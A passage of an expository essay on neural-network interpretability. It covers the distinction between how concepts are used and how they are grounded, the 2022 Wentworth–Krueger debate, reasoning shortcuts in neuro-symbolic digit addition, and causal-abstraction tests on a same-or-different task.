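# How neural networks use concepts, and what ties those concepts to the world: two questions for interpretability

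## Two questions about a concept inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit the examples or goals that the designers supplied. The finished network may translate French or recognise faces, but the people who built it cannot tell from the weights how it does so. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its explanations often mention concepts. For example, a researcher may report that a language model has a concept of Texas, or of truth, and that this concept helped produce an answer.

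A report of that kind leaves two questions open. The first, about use, is what the network's later computation does with the concept. The second, about grounding, is what makes it a concept of Texas rather than of Oklahoma or of the word "Texas". An explanation can answer either question without answering the other, and researchers have disagreed about which one interpretability is meant to answer.

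### Activations, vehicles and contents

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In the simplest networks, the units that compute them (called "neurons") are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network of this type by hand. Two of its units receive the same two inputs, x and y. One computes x − y, the other computes y − x, and both replace negative results with zero. Inputs of 7 and 7 give activations of 0 and 0, inputs of 7 and 4 give 3 and 0, and inputs of 4 and 7 give 0 and 3. The two activations are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so later units can use the pair as a signal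 of whether the inputs match.

The network has a concept of sameness in the sense that some internal state varies with a category a person can name, and later computation depends on that variation. This doesn't require the network to think. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and what it stands for the content. In this example, the vehicle is the pair of activations and the content is the sameness of the inputs. The vehicle is usually more complex in a large network. A language model may have thousands of activations at a single point in its computation. Together they form a vector, which is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the vehicle of a concept may be a direction in that space that involves many neurons.

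Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for either the vehicle inside the network or the thing it represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In one, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, weights connect features, so features are inside the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features", which are in the photograph. In work on language models, "feature" now usually means a vehicle, specifically a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

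The question of use is what part the vehicle plays in the algorithm after it has taken its value. There are two kinds of grounding. Input grounding covers which inputs set the vehicle to which value, and by what computation. World grounding, which philosophers call referential grounding, is whatever makes the vehicle stand for a particular thing outside the model.

Knowing a variable's input grounding doesn't always settle what the variable stands for. Suppose a garden controller's program has a variable named "rain", which switches to 1 when a gauge on the lawn has collected a millimetre of water. An engineer can know this completely and still not know whether the variable stands for rain or for water in the gauge. If the sprinkler sets it to 1 on a dry day, the value is a misrepresentation if the variable stands for rain, but correct if it stands for water in the gauge. In *Mechanistic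 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) raise the same puzzle about animals, asking what makes an internal state stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things.

### A diagram without its labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) disputes the common belief that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. Wentworth's example is a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Arrows run from the season to rain and to a sprinkler, from both of those to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. Wentworth argues that the diagram is easy to follow because of its labels, which play no part in the mathematics.

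In a simpler version without the season, rain and the sprinkler are independent. Rain falls on a given day with probability 0.3, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.5, and the pavement is wet if either happens. It stays dry only if neither happens, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so P(wet) = 0.65. Every rainy day is a wet day, so P(rain given wet) = 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

The diagram also shows what happens when someone intervenes from outside. If someone disconnects the sprinkler, the pavement is wet with probability 0.3. If someone empties a bucket over the pavement, it is certainly wet, but the chance of rain stays at 0.3, because forcing an effect does not change its causes.

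With their names removed, the nodes can be called A, B and C. Wentworth substitutes sleep as the subject, with room temperature and exercise among the causes. A could then stand for a hot bedroom, B for a day without exercise, and C for a bad night's sleep.

| Quantity | Pavement labels | Sleep labels | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | rain | hot bedroom | 0.3 |
| P(B) | sprinkler runs | no exercise | 0.5 |
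| P(C) | wet pavement | bad night | 0.65 |
| P(A given C) | rain, given a wet pavement | hot bedroom, given a bad night | 0.46 |
| P(C) with B prevented | wet pavement, sprinkler disconnected | bad night, exercise guaranteed | 0.3 |
| P(A) with C forced | rain, after the bucket | hot bedroom, after an alarm at 3 a.m. | 0.3 |

Every number remains valid. Wentworth anticipates the reply that the diagram was never meant to connect labels to real objects. He accepts this, but claims that making that connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". For him, success with a neural network would mean finding a neuron that responds robustly and specifically to trees. The matching task for a causal diagram is to pick a node, ignore its name, and find out what in the world it corresponds to. A node labelled "tree" is no easier to check this way than an unlabelled neuron.

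Structure can still narrow down what the nodes represent, though. Suppose someone tells us that the unlabelled diagram represents rain, a sprinkler and a pavement, in a town where it rains on three days in ten and the sprinkler runs on one day in two. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three nodes. The shape of the diagram rules out four, because only C depends on the other nodes, so C must be the pavement. The probabilities rule out one more, because A has a probability of 0.3 and must be the rain, which leaves B as the sprinkler. If both causes had a probability of 0.4, we could swap their names without changing any of the numbers, and we couldn't tell from the diagram which was which.

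So a person who knows the subject matter, and roughly how often things happen in it, can work out many of the names from the structure. But the diagram alone doesn't show what the subject matter is, because it fits sleep just as well.

A commenter under Wentworth's post agreed with the argument but objected to the title. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, it is clearly correct to call deep learning less interpretable. If the two methods need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the statement may still be literally true, but a person can understand neither system. The commenter would have preferred a title saying that systems of logic and probability can also turn into giant messes. Another reader thought that a probabilistic model flexible enough to compete with deep learning would have about as many parameters, and that it could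 have far fewer only where people already understand the process, as in a physics experiment, or where the data are too noisy to support anything but a simple model.

The objection about size seems right, but it applies mostly to the question of how a network uses its concepts. Anyone can trace how five nodes affect one another. Fewer nodes also means fewer meanings to establish, but establishing what each node means still takes as much work as it would for a neuron.

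### Krueger and Wentworth in October 2022

On 31 October 2022 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger challenged the argument about labels in *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He argued that if capable and interpretable systems are possible at all, building them from understandable parts is probably better than reverse engineering trained networks. In his analogy, someone who wants a safe vehicle and has a broken car and a healthy elephant would do better to repair the car than to tinker with the elephant. The car stood for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules over symbols.

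Wentworth replied in a comment that his argument about labels applied here. He wrote that nobody has a broken car, only something like the car in the Stone Age cartoon *The Flintstones*, which looks like a car only as long as the legs running underneath are hidden. On this view, symbolic systems appear to work because people quietly supply the meanings, and the reason to study the elephant is to learn the mechanics that nobody yet knows.

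Krueger gave two answers. In the first, he granted for the sake of argument that nobody understands the principles needed to build the car. Interpretability would then be much harder too, he said, because people would have to learn those principles from its tools. He added that the usual stated purpose of interpretability is instead to detect whether a model is doing something bad, such as deceiving people. His second answer distinguished how concepts are used from how they are grounded. He restated Wentworth's case as two claims, that interpretability is about understanding how concepts are grounded and that symbolic methods reveal nothing about how their concepts are grounded. He objected that much interpretability work tries to find out "how concepts are used in a higher-level algorithm", and that Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to this work. He added that one reason to use symbolic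 methods is to impose properties such as modularity on that algorithm.

Wentworth said he partially accepted this, and that understanding almost anything inside a network, including its algorithms, will probably help. But for Wentworth, whose own research looks for the internal structures that correspond to things in the world, the hard part is assigning external meaning to internal structure, and much interpretability work does not aim at it. He said that the hybrid systems Krueger favoured also need this step, because their symbols mean what the designers intended only if somebody connects them to the right neural structures. Training a network to emit a certain symbol for certain inputs does not guarantee the connection. Hybrid systems that learn to read handwritten digits and then apply fixed rules of addition have since provided a clear example. He argued that modularity has the same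 problem, because knowing how modules fit together is of limited use if nobody robustly knows what the symbols they exchange mean.

How limited this knowledge is depends on what one wants to do with it. Someone who has the garden diagram without labels knows that A or B is enough for C, can forecast C for every combination of the two, and knows that blocking B brings C down from 65 days in a hundred to 30. This is real knowledge of a mechanism, and it supports intervention on the model, but they can't use it to decide whether to close a valve or go for a run. A person who studies a network to predict its outputs may need little more than this knowledge of the mechanism, while a person who wants to know whether the network is deceiving somebody needs to know which internal state concerns deception.

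In the last turn of the exchange, Krueger could find no substantive disagreement and suspected that the dispute was over the word "interpretability". Wentworth had called interpretability a necessary step towards symbols with robustly correct meanings. Krueger thought this was false if the word means the methods people currently practise. He also thought it was false if the word means understanding the grounding well enough to be justifiably confident in it, because the grounding could be good without anyone having good reason to be confident in it. If the word just means having good grounding, he considered the claim a tautology. He also thought that confidence might come from elsewhere, such as a principled theory of training or plain experiment.

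Krueger had another doubt, which he said he was struggling to articulate: perhaps "there is no clear boundary between symbols and non-symbols". A diagram has one symbol per node, but in a network somebody has to decide which activations count as a node. Geiger and colleagues make this doubt more concrete. They argue that the vehicles in trained networks may be regions in the space of possible activations, a proposal they take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, and are generally not single neurons or groups of neurons. In some circuits, one can pick out a vehicle only by describing the operation that would put the system into the relevant state. Geiger and colleagues also hold that describing the algorithm helps to divide a system into variables. If so, identifying a symbol depends partly on facts about how it is used, and one has to identify it before asking what grounds its meaning.

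### Three conditions for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long faced this problem with brains, and several of them agree on what an internal state must do to count as representing something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three conditions common in that literature into tests for language models. She divides the model at a chosen point into an upstream part, which turns each input into an activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. The candidate vehicle (the thing that might do the representing) is the whole pattern of activation vectors across the inputs of a task, because a single vector carries information only relative to the others that might have occurred.

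Her condition of information requires that the pattern carry information about the property in question, for instance whether a word is a noun. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. They train it on labeled activations and then try it on new inputs. The mutual information between the property Z and the activations h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so it gives a lower bound on this information. For example, if a property has two equally common values, its uncertainty is one bit, and if a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the property.

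This is evidence about input grounding, but it is incomplete. It shows that inputs with and without the property lead to different activations, but not what computation produces the difference or whether anything downstream depends on it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives an example of information that goes unused. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map does nothing that relates to the ink, so for that person the map represents only the streets.

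The condition of use requires that the system use the information to perform its task, which excludes cases like the ink. Harding tests this by removing the information from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether performance gets worse. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the downstream part of the system decodes it. She therefore asks that the intervention make every plausible and successful probe less certain, where plausible probes might be, for example, linear and no bigger than necessary. Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult, because one vector can carry several properties at once. An attempt to erase whether a noun is singular might also damage information about the sentence's grammar, and then a drop in performance would prove little about whether the system uses the noun's number.

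An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether a network uses a concept in a particular way. The experimenter replaces part of the network's activity with the activity another input would have produced, then observes the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit simple enough to do this by hand. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B1 is 1 if the first two inputs match, B2 is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B1 and B2 have the same value.

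On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, both middle variables are 1 and the output is 1. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the variable B2 is 0. If we copy that 0 into the run on 1, 1, 1, 1, the output changes to 0, although all four inputs still match. A researcher can make the corresponding replacements in a neural network, over many pairs of inputs. If the outputs keep changing as they would in the circuit, that is evidence that the network uses the chosen vehicle the way the circuit uses B2.

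Harding's last condition, misrepresentation, is that an activation vector must be able, at least in principle, to be wrong about the property. In one of her imagined cases, BERT, a language model from 2018, has been further trained to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong about a word. Roughly, Harding counts a state as incorrect when it causes the downstream part of the network, working as usual, to process the input as if it had a label that it does not have.

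Here the tests bear on the question of content, because a variable can be wrong only relative to a standard of correctness. A middle variable's role in the circuit can supply much of that standard. Geiger and colleagues assume that the last two inputs already stand for the expressions on two faces, and that the output stands for yes or no. Given these meanings at the ends of the circuit, B2 stands for the faces having the same expression, so it is wrong if an experimenter forces it to 0 while both faces smile.

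A problem arises when a network follows the circuit almost perfectly. Suppose it treats one mismatched pair of inputs as a match. We could say that its vehicle stands for sameness and misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly stands for the contrived property of being either the same or that one pair. The contrived description fits the network exactly. The description in terms of sameness is simpler and may predict more, and it has further support if the larger system containing the network treats the answer for that pair as an error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation by such middle states seems to depend on the freedom to prefer a simple, slightly inaccurate description to an exact one. That is a considerable concession, since on many accounts a state that could never be wrong does not represent anything.

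Yetman's conditions for representation do not include the ability to misrepresent. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman also doesn't make representation depend on success. A traveller who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will regularly get lost but still has a map of the city.

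None of these conditions is enough on its own to establish world grounding. Harding stipulates the task, and with it the standard of correctness, to avoid the question of whether a model's states mean anything about the world independently of human interpretation. This causes little trouble when the property is a part of speech, because nouns and verbs are in the text. For properties of the world beyond the text, she notes, an account of content by role also needs either a separate theory of reference or roles that extend outside the model. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. A state could meet all four of Yetman's conditions whether its content is rain or the word "rain".

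## Adding handwritten digits: correct rules, wrong concepts

One type of neuro-symbolic system that Krueger defended in 2022 has two parts. A network called the concept extractor turns an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of symbols. A fixed program then applies rules to those symbols to compute an answer. People write the rules, so they know how the system uses each concept, but not whether the network produces each symbol for the right inputs.

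The standard test is an addition task that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018 with DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The system receives images of two handwritten digits and must output their sum. The training examples give the correct sum but not the individual digits, because labels for concepts are expensive to collect. The network is meant to learn to recognise the digits from the sums and the rule of addition.

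For each image, the network outputs a probability for every digit. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that give a particular sum:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over every c that gives the answer y

Here x is the pair of images, c is a pair of digits and y is the sum. Suppose the images show a 2 and a 3, in that order, and the network gives each image a probability of 0.9 of being the correct digit and 0.1 of being the other one. The sum 5 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Training changes the weights to push this total towards 1. The wrong pair, 3 and 2, counts towards the total in the same way as the right pair.

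### Four sums and three readings

Suppose that one classifier reads both images, one at a time, and can answer only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. We train it on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. We write r(2) for the digit it reports for an image of a 2, and likewise for the other digits. The first sum requires r(0) = 0, and the second then requires r(1) = 1. The other two require r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2). So r(2) can't be 0 or 1, because r(4) would have to be 6 or 5, which the classifier cannot output. It can be 2, 3 or 4, so three ways of reading the images of 2, 3 and 4 fit the training data: (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2).

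| | Reading (2, 3, 4) | Reading (3, 2, 3) | Reading (4, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3, in training | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 + 4, in training | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 + 4, not in training | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

These systems give the same answers on new images of the four training sums, but on 3 + 4 they give 7, 5 and 3. The program adds correctly every time, but two of the systems give it the wrong numbers to add.

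Use and input grounding give the symbol 3 different meanings here. The program uses it as the number three, but under the reading (3, 2, 3) the network produces it for images of a 2 or a 4. By Harding's criterion for misrepresentation, the output is wrong because it causes the program to process a 2 as if it were a 3. If the symbol instead meant "a 2 or a 4", the network would never make a mistake, but adding the symbols would make no sense.

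Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal definition of such cases, which they call reasoning shortcuts. Let G be the true concepts behind an input X, let C be the learned concepts, and let K be the rules. A learned distribution p_θ(C | X), where θ stands for the network's weights, is a reasoning shortcut if

L(p_θ, D, K) = max over θ′ of L(p_θ′, D, K), and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

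L is the average log-probability that the system assigns to the correct answers in the training set D, and p* is the true distribution. All three readings above give every training sum a probability of 1, so L equals 0, its highest possible value. No other setting of the weights would fit the training answers better, even though two of the readings get the concepts wrong. Neither more training nor more images of the same four sums will correct those two readings.

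Training also doesn't leave the classifier as uncertain as it should be. Suppose it gives equal weight to the readings (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 3), so that it reports 2 or 3 with equal probability for images of either digit. Because it classifies each image separately, an image of a 2 and an image of a 3 are equally likely to be read as 2 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 3 and 3, and only half of these pairs add up to 5. The classifier fits the data better if it always uses one reading, but the data don't favour the correct one.

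Adding different data to the training set can rule out both shortcuts. Any one of the eleven other pairs of digits from 0 to 4 would be enough, except 1 + 1. If training covers all pairs, the pairs of equal digits alone determine r. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 requires r(2) + r(2) = 4, so r(2) is 2, and the same argument works for every other digit.

This argument works only if the classifier reads each image separately. A network that reads both images together can read 1 and 3 as 2 and 2, and still read every other pair correctly. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the full task, training on all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9. They trained three kinds of system repeatedly, until they had 30 copies of each that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When the networks read both images together, shortcuts affected 96.7% of the copies of DeepProbLog, 82.9% of those that used the semantic loss (a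 training penalty for breaking the rules), and all of the Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. When the networks read the digits separately, no copy had a shortcut.

### Counting the readings that fit

The same paper gives a formula for the number of readings that fit a task. Let α be a map from true concepts to learned ones, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The formula counts the maps α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of concepts g in the training data. It assumes that each input shows one definite combination of concepts and each combination has one correct answer.

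In the example there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign a digit from 0 to 4 to each of the five kinds of image. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 leaves 625 of them, 0 + 1 = 1 leaves 125, 2 + 3 = 5 leaves 20, and 2 + 4 = 6 leaves 3. One of these three is correct, and the other two are shortcuts.

Four things affect the number of shortcuts: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the quantity training optimises, and the maps the network can learn. To show the effect of the rules, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for a pair of concepts that are each 0 or 1. If the answer is twice the first concept plus the second, every combination has its own answer and there are no shortcuts. If the answer is whether at least one concept is 1, three combinations share an answer, and the network can confuse them without changing its answer.

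Even with complete data and one shared classifier, a network can still learn the wrong concepts. Suppose the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ. A classifier that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every answer right. In 2023, Kaifu Wang and colleagues identified the condition needed to prevent this. When both inputs are the same symbol, the rule must give a different answer for each symbol. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums, but comparing bits doesn't, because the answer is "same" for both pairs.

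The number of possible maps grows quickly when the network reads the whole input at once. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, there are M^M ways to map them to one another without changing that answer. Five ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 4 add up to 4, so that sum alone allows 3,125 maps. In a driving task discussed below, 280 combinations of concepts lead to "stop", which allows 280²⁸⁰ maps, a number with 686 digits.

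*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces countrss, a tool that does the counting before anyone trains a network. It writes the constraints as a logical formula and uses existing software to count the solutions, approximately for larger tasks. For a rule that is true when three bits are all 1, it found six assignments that fit complete data, including the correct one. For a rule that is true when the number of 1s is odd, it found 24 with complete data and 192 with a single training example. Takemura and colleagues (2026) proposed a procedure for the simpler problem of checking whether any shortcut exists.

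If the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that reaches the best possible likelihood has learned the correct concepts, according to a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues that the 2026 overview restates. This holds at least for designs such as DeepProbLog, in which blending combinations with different answers makes the system less certain of its answer.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving task, BDD-OIA, uses real dashcam images. A system uses 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light" and "person", to decide whether the car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The task's rules require the car to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will still stop at the right times. But if engineers put the same network into an ambulance, with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

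The system will also give false explanations, reporting that it stopped for a red light when there was none. If an engineer uses its "pedestrian" symbol in a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof will not establish that, because the symbol doesn't reliably stand for pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task without labels for the concepts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it reports, and has a maximum of 100. The system scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap, because the extractor scored only 60.3 on concepts even when it was trained directly on labels for all of them. The 21-point difference between 39.4 and 60.3 is a better estimate of how much the missing information about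 concepts lowered the concept score.

To see what happens when the rules change, Bortolotti and colleagues made a version with computer-generated traffic scenes and tested trained systems under the ambulance's rules. One was a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It also predicts named concepts and computes its answer from them, but it learns a weighted sum for the last step instead of applying written rules. It needs labels for at least some concepts, because otherwise its middle layer would be like any other layer. Here it had about 700 labelled examples covering nine concepts.

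| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

All the figures are F1 scores. The ordinary network was the best at choosing actions, but its score fell furthest when the rules changed. The last system, which builds on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, had the lowest concept score but the smallest drop, which doesn't fit a simple account in which poor concepts cause poor transfer. However, neither this system nor the ordinary network has explicit concepts, so the researchers had to extract them from the activations afterwards. The extraction method adds noise, which may partly explain the two low concept scores. The bottleneck model probably did poorly on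 actions because a weighted sum is too simple to express the traffic rules.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the four-sum example, labeling images of 2 is enough, because the sums then determine r(3) and r(4). Labels for 0 and 1 would add nothing, because the sums already determine r(0) and r(1).

Labels that are sufficient in theory may not be enough in practice, because the theory describes the best solutions available and training doesn't always find them. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on 16 of the 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, eight pairs of even digits and eight of odd ones, and supplied labels for only 4 and 9. In principle, those labels and the sums determine every other digit. Yet the concept scores were 0.1 out of 100 for DeepProbLog, 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks and 21.5 for the system with the semantic loss.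 Adding a penalty for using some of the ten digits more often than others raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5, respectively. On the real driving images, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its score for actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2.

Labels cost money, and a flexible network may need them for every combination of concepts. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. A cheaper option is to label a few examples of each concept and have the network classify new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the examples of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's activations. The method prevented shortcuts on digits and simple shapes but not on the real driving task, where full labelling also failed.

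Large pretrained models could supply the labels instead of people. The 2026 overview advises caution about this, citing Debole and colleagues (2025) on the risk that such labels add substantial noise to training, and Wüst and colleagues (2025) for the finding that these models can get even basic concepts wrong. The errors that would matter most are those that match a shortcut, because the four sums would not expose them. If the pretrained model labelled every 2 as a 3, the classifier could learn the reading (3, 2, 3) and fit both the labels and the sums perfectly. If it labelled every 2 as a 0, no reading could satisfy both, and the poor fit would reveal the problem.

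Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can rule out wrong readings, because each task adds rules. Suppose the classifier must also give the product of the digits. The product 2 × 3 = 6 rules out the reading (4, 1, 2), which gives 4, but not (3, 2, 3), which also gives 6. The product 2 × 4 = 8 rules out (3, 2, 3), which gives 9, but not (4, 1, 2). Together they leave only the correct reading. In a similar experiment by Marconato and colleagues with the digits 0 to 3, concept scores for three kinds of system were almost zero after training on addition alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 after training on multiplication alone, and at least 98.3 after training on both. However, someone must find a suitable second task and label its answers. The choice of task also matters. Sums and products don't depend on the order of the digits, so they can't separate two digits that appear only with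 each other.

Another remedy, which needs no extra labels, is to add a second network that must reconstruct the image from the reported digit and a description of the handwriting. This penalises any reading that reports two different digits as the same one. Both shortcuts in the four-sum example do this, since (3, 2, 3) reports a 3 for both 2 and 4, and (4, 1, 2) reports a 1 for both 1 and 3. Perfect reconstruction would therefore eliminate them.

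But a shortcut can also swap digits without merging any. In the experiment with even and odd pairs, a network can read 4 as 9 and 8 as 3 and still get 4 + 8 = 12, and it can swap the other digits so that all the training sums stay correct. Reconstruction cannot rule out this swap even in theory. Adding reconstruction in the experiment left all the concept scores at 0.1 or below and lowered the score for sums in Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3.

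If designers can't remove the shortcuts, they can at least make the system report its uncertainty. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several concept extractors one after another, rewarding each one for getting the answers right and for assigning different concepts from the earlier ones. The system then averages their outputs. With one extractor for each of the three readings above, the average would identify 0 and 1 with full confidence but give an image of a 2 equal chances of being a 2, a 3 or a 4. It would still give 2 + 3 = 5 a probability of 1, but for 3 + 4 it would divide the probability equally between 7, 5 and 3.

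Marconato and colleagues tested this on sums of digits from 0 to 4, with training pairs that determined only the digit 0. Standard systems got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits, and they were almost always confident. With DeepProbLog, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits from 69 to 37 percentage points. On the real driving images, it reduced the gap for concepts from 84 to 58 points, which is still large. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, and they used between five and ten.

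The method shows people where labels would help most, but it doesn't correct the concepts itself. In a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen by this measure of uncertainty raised concept accuracy above 90%. Labels chosen at random, or by the confidence of a single DeepProbLog system, left it at around 75%.

### What the rules could not secure

The addition task supports Wentworth's warning in the 2022 exchange about symbols whose meaning nobody has established. The system is fully modular and anyone can read its one rule, but its symbol for three can end up assigned to images of 2s and 4s. Modularity still helps in a less obvious way. Because the same module reads each digit separately, sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 can determine what its outputs mean.

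Counting shortcuts also supports Krueger's suggestion that a principled theory of training might give people confidence in a system's concepts. If the count is zero, and the system fits its training answers as well as possible, people have good reason to trust its concepts without examining the network's internals. This holds only if the designers have listed the right concepts and written the right rules, and if later inputs resemble those in training. It also depends on correct sums supplied by people who could already read the digits.

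## Judging same or different: a known role, and doubts about what it proves

In the addition task, people wrote the rules, and the open question was what the symbols stood for. When a network instead learns a whole task from examples, researchers have to find out by experiment which algorithm it follows, if any. Several studies have done this with a task from animal psychology that David Premack introduced in 1983.

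In the hierarchical equality task, the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for A, A and B, B, because both pairs match, and for A, B and C, D, because neither pair matches. It is no for A, B and C, C, because only one pair matches. The task is called hierarchical because it involves a relation between relations. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do it with some help from explicit symbols, while pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers thought the task required a symbolic system and doubted that neural networks would generalise in the right way.

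In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small three-layer network on the task, representing each object as a random list of numbers. The network answered every test question correctly, although none of the test objects had appeared in training.

The obvious algorithm is the circuit from the opening section, in which B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and the output compares the two. Correct answers don't show that the network works this way, because other algorithms would give the same answers. One could compute B1 and do everything else in a single step. Another could store the first object and make all the comparisons at the end.

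### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard say what it takes to implement an algorithm in terms of causal abstraction, a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm in which interventions on one match interventions on the other. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ a function that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a counterpart,

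τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run(L_i) is the state the network reaches when it runs under the intervention. So intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

The alignment map τ defines which network states count as which values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually build it in two steps. They first apply an invertible function φ to a layer's activations h, which gives a new list of numbers of the same length, z = φ(h). They then assign a separate group of numbers in z to each variable and leave the rest unassigned. In the simplest case, φ changes nothing, and each variable corresponds to a group of neurons.

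The hand-built network from the opening section is an example of the simplest case. Its first layer has the two units described there for each pair of inputs. Call the first pair's units a and b, and the second pair's units c and d. The next layer computes four numbers:

p = max(0, a + b − c − d)

q = max(0, c + d − a − b)

r = a + b

s = c + d

The output is max(0, p + q − 0.99r − 0.99s). Zero means "same" and any positive number means "different".

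Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer should be "different". We take a source input whose first pair is 0, 1 and copy its values of a and b into this run.

| | a, b | c, d | p, q, r, s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01, "different" |
| Same inputs, a and b from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, "same" |

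In the second row, the sum before the last step is −1.98, which becomes 0. The algorithm predicts this change, because the replacement sets B1 to 0, B2 is already 0, and the circuit gives "same" when the two are equal. "Same" is the wrong answer for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, but the circuit would also give it after the same intervention. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for each variable, few enough to check them all, and they all match.

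### Rotating the activations

Trained networks rarely divide roles this neatly among their neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched the first layer of their network for groups of neurons that played the roles of B1 and B2. The best groups they found behaved as the algorithm predicts in 60% of interventions, compared with 50% by chance.

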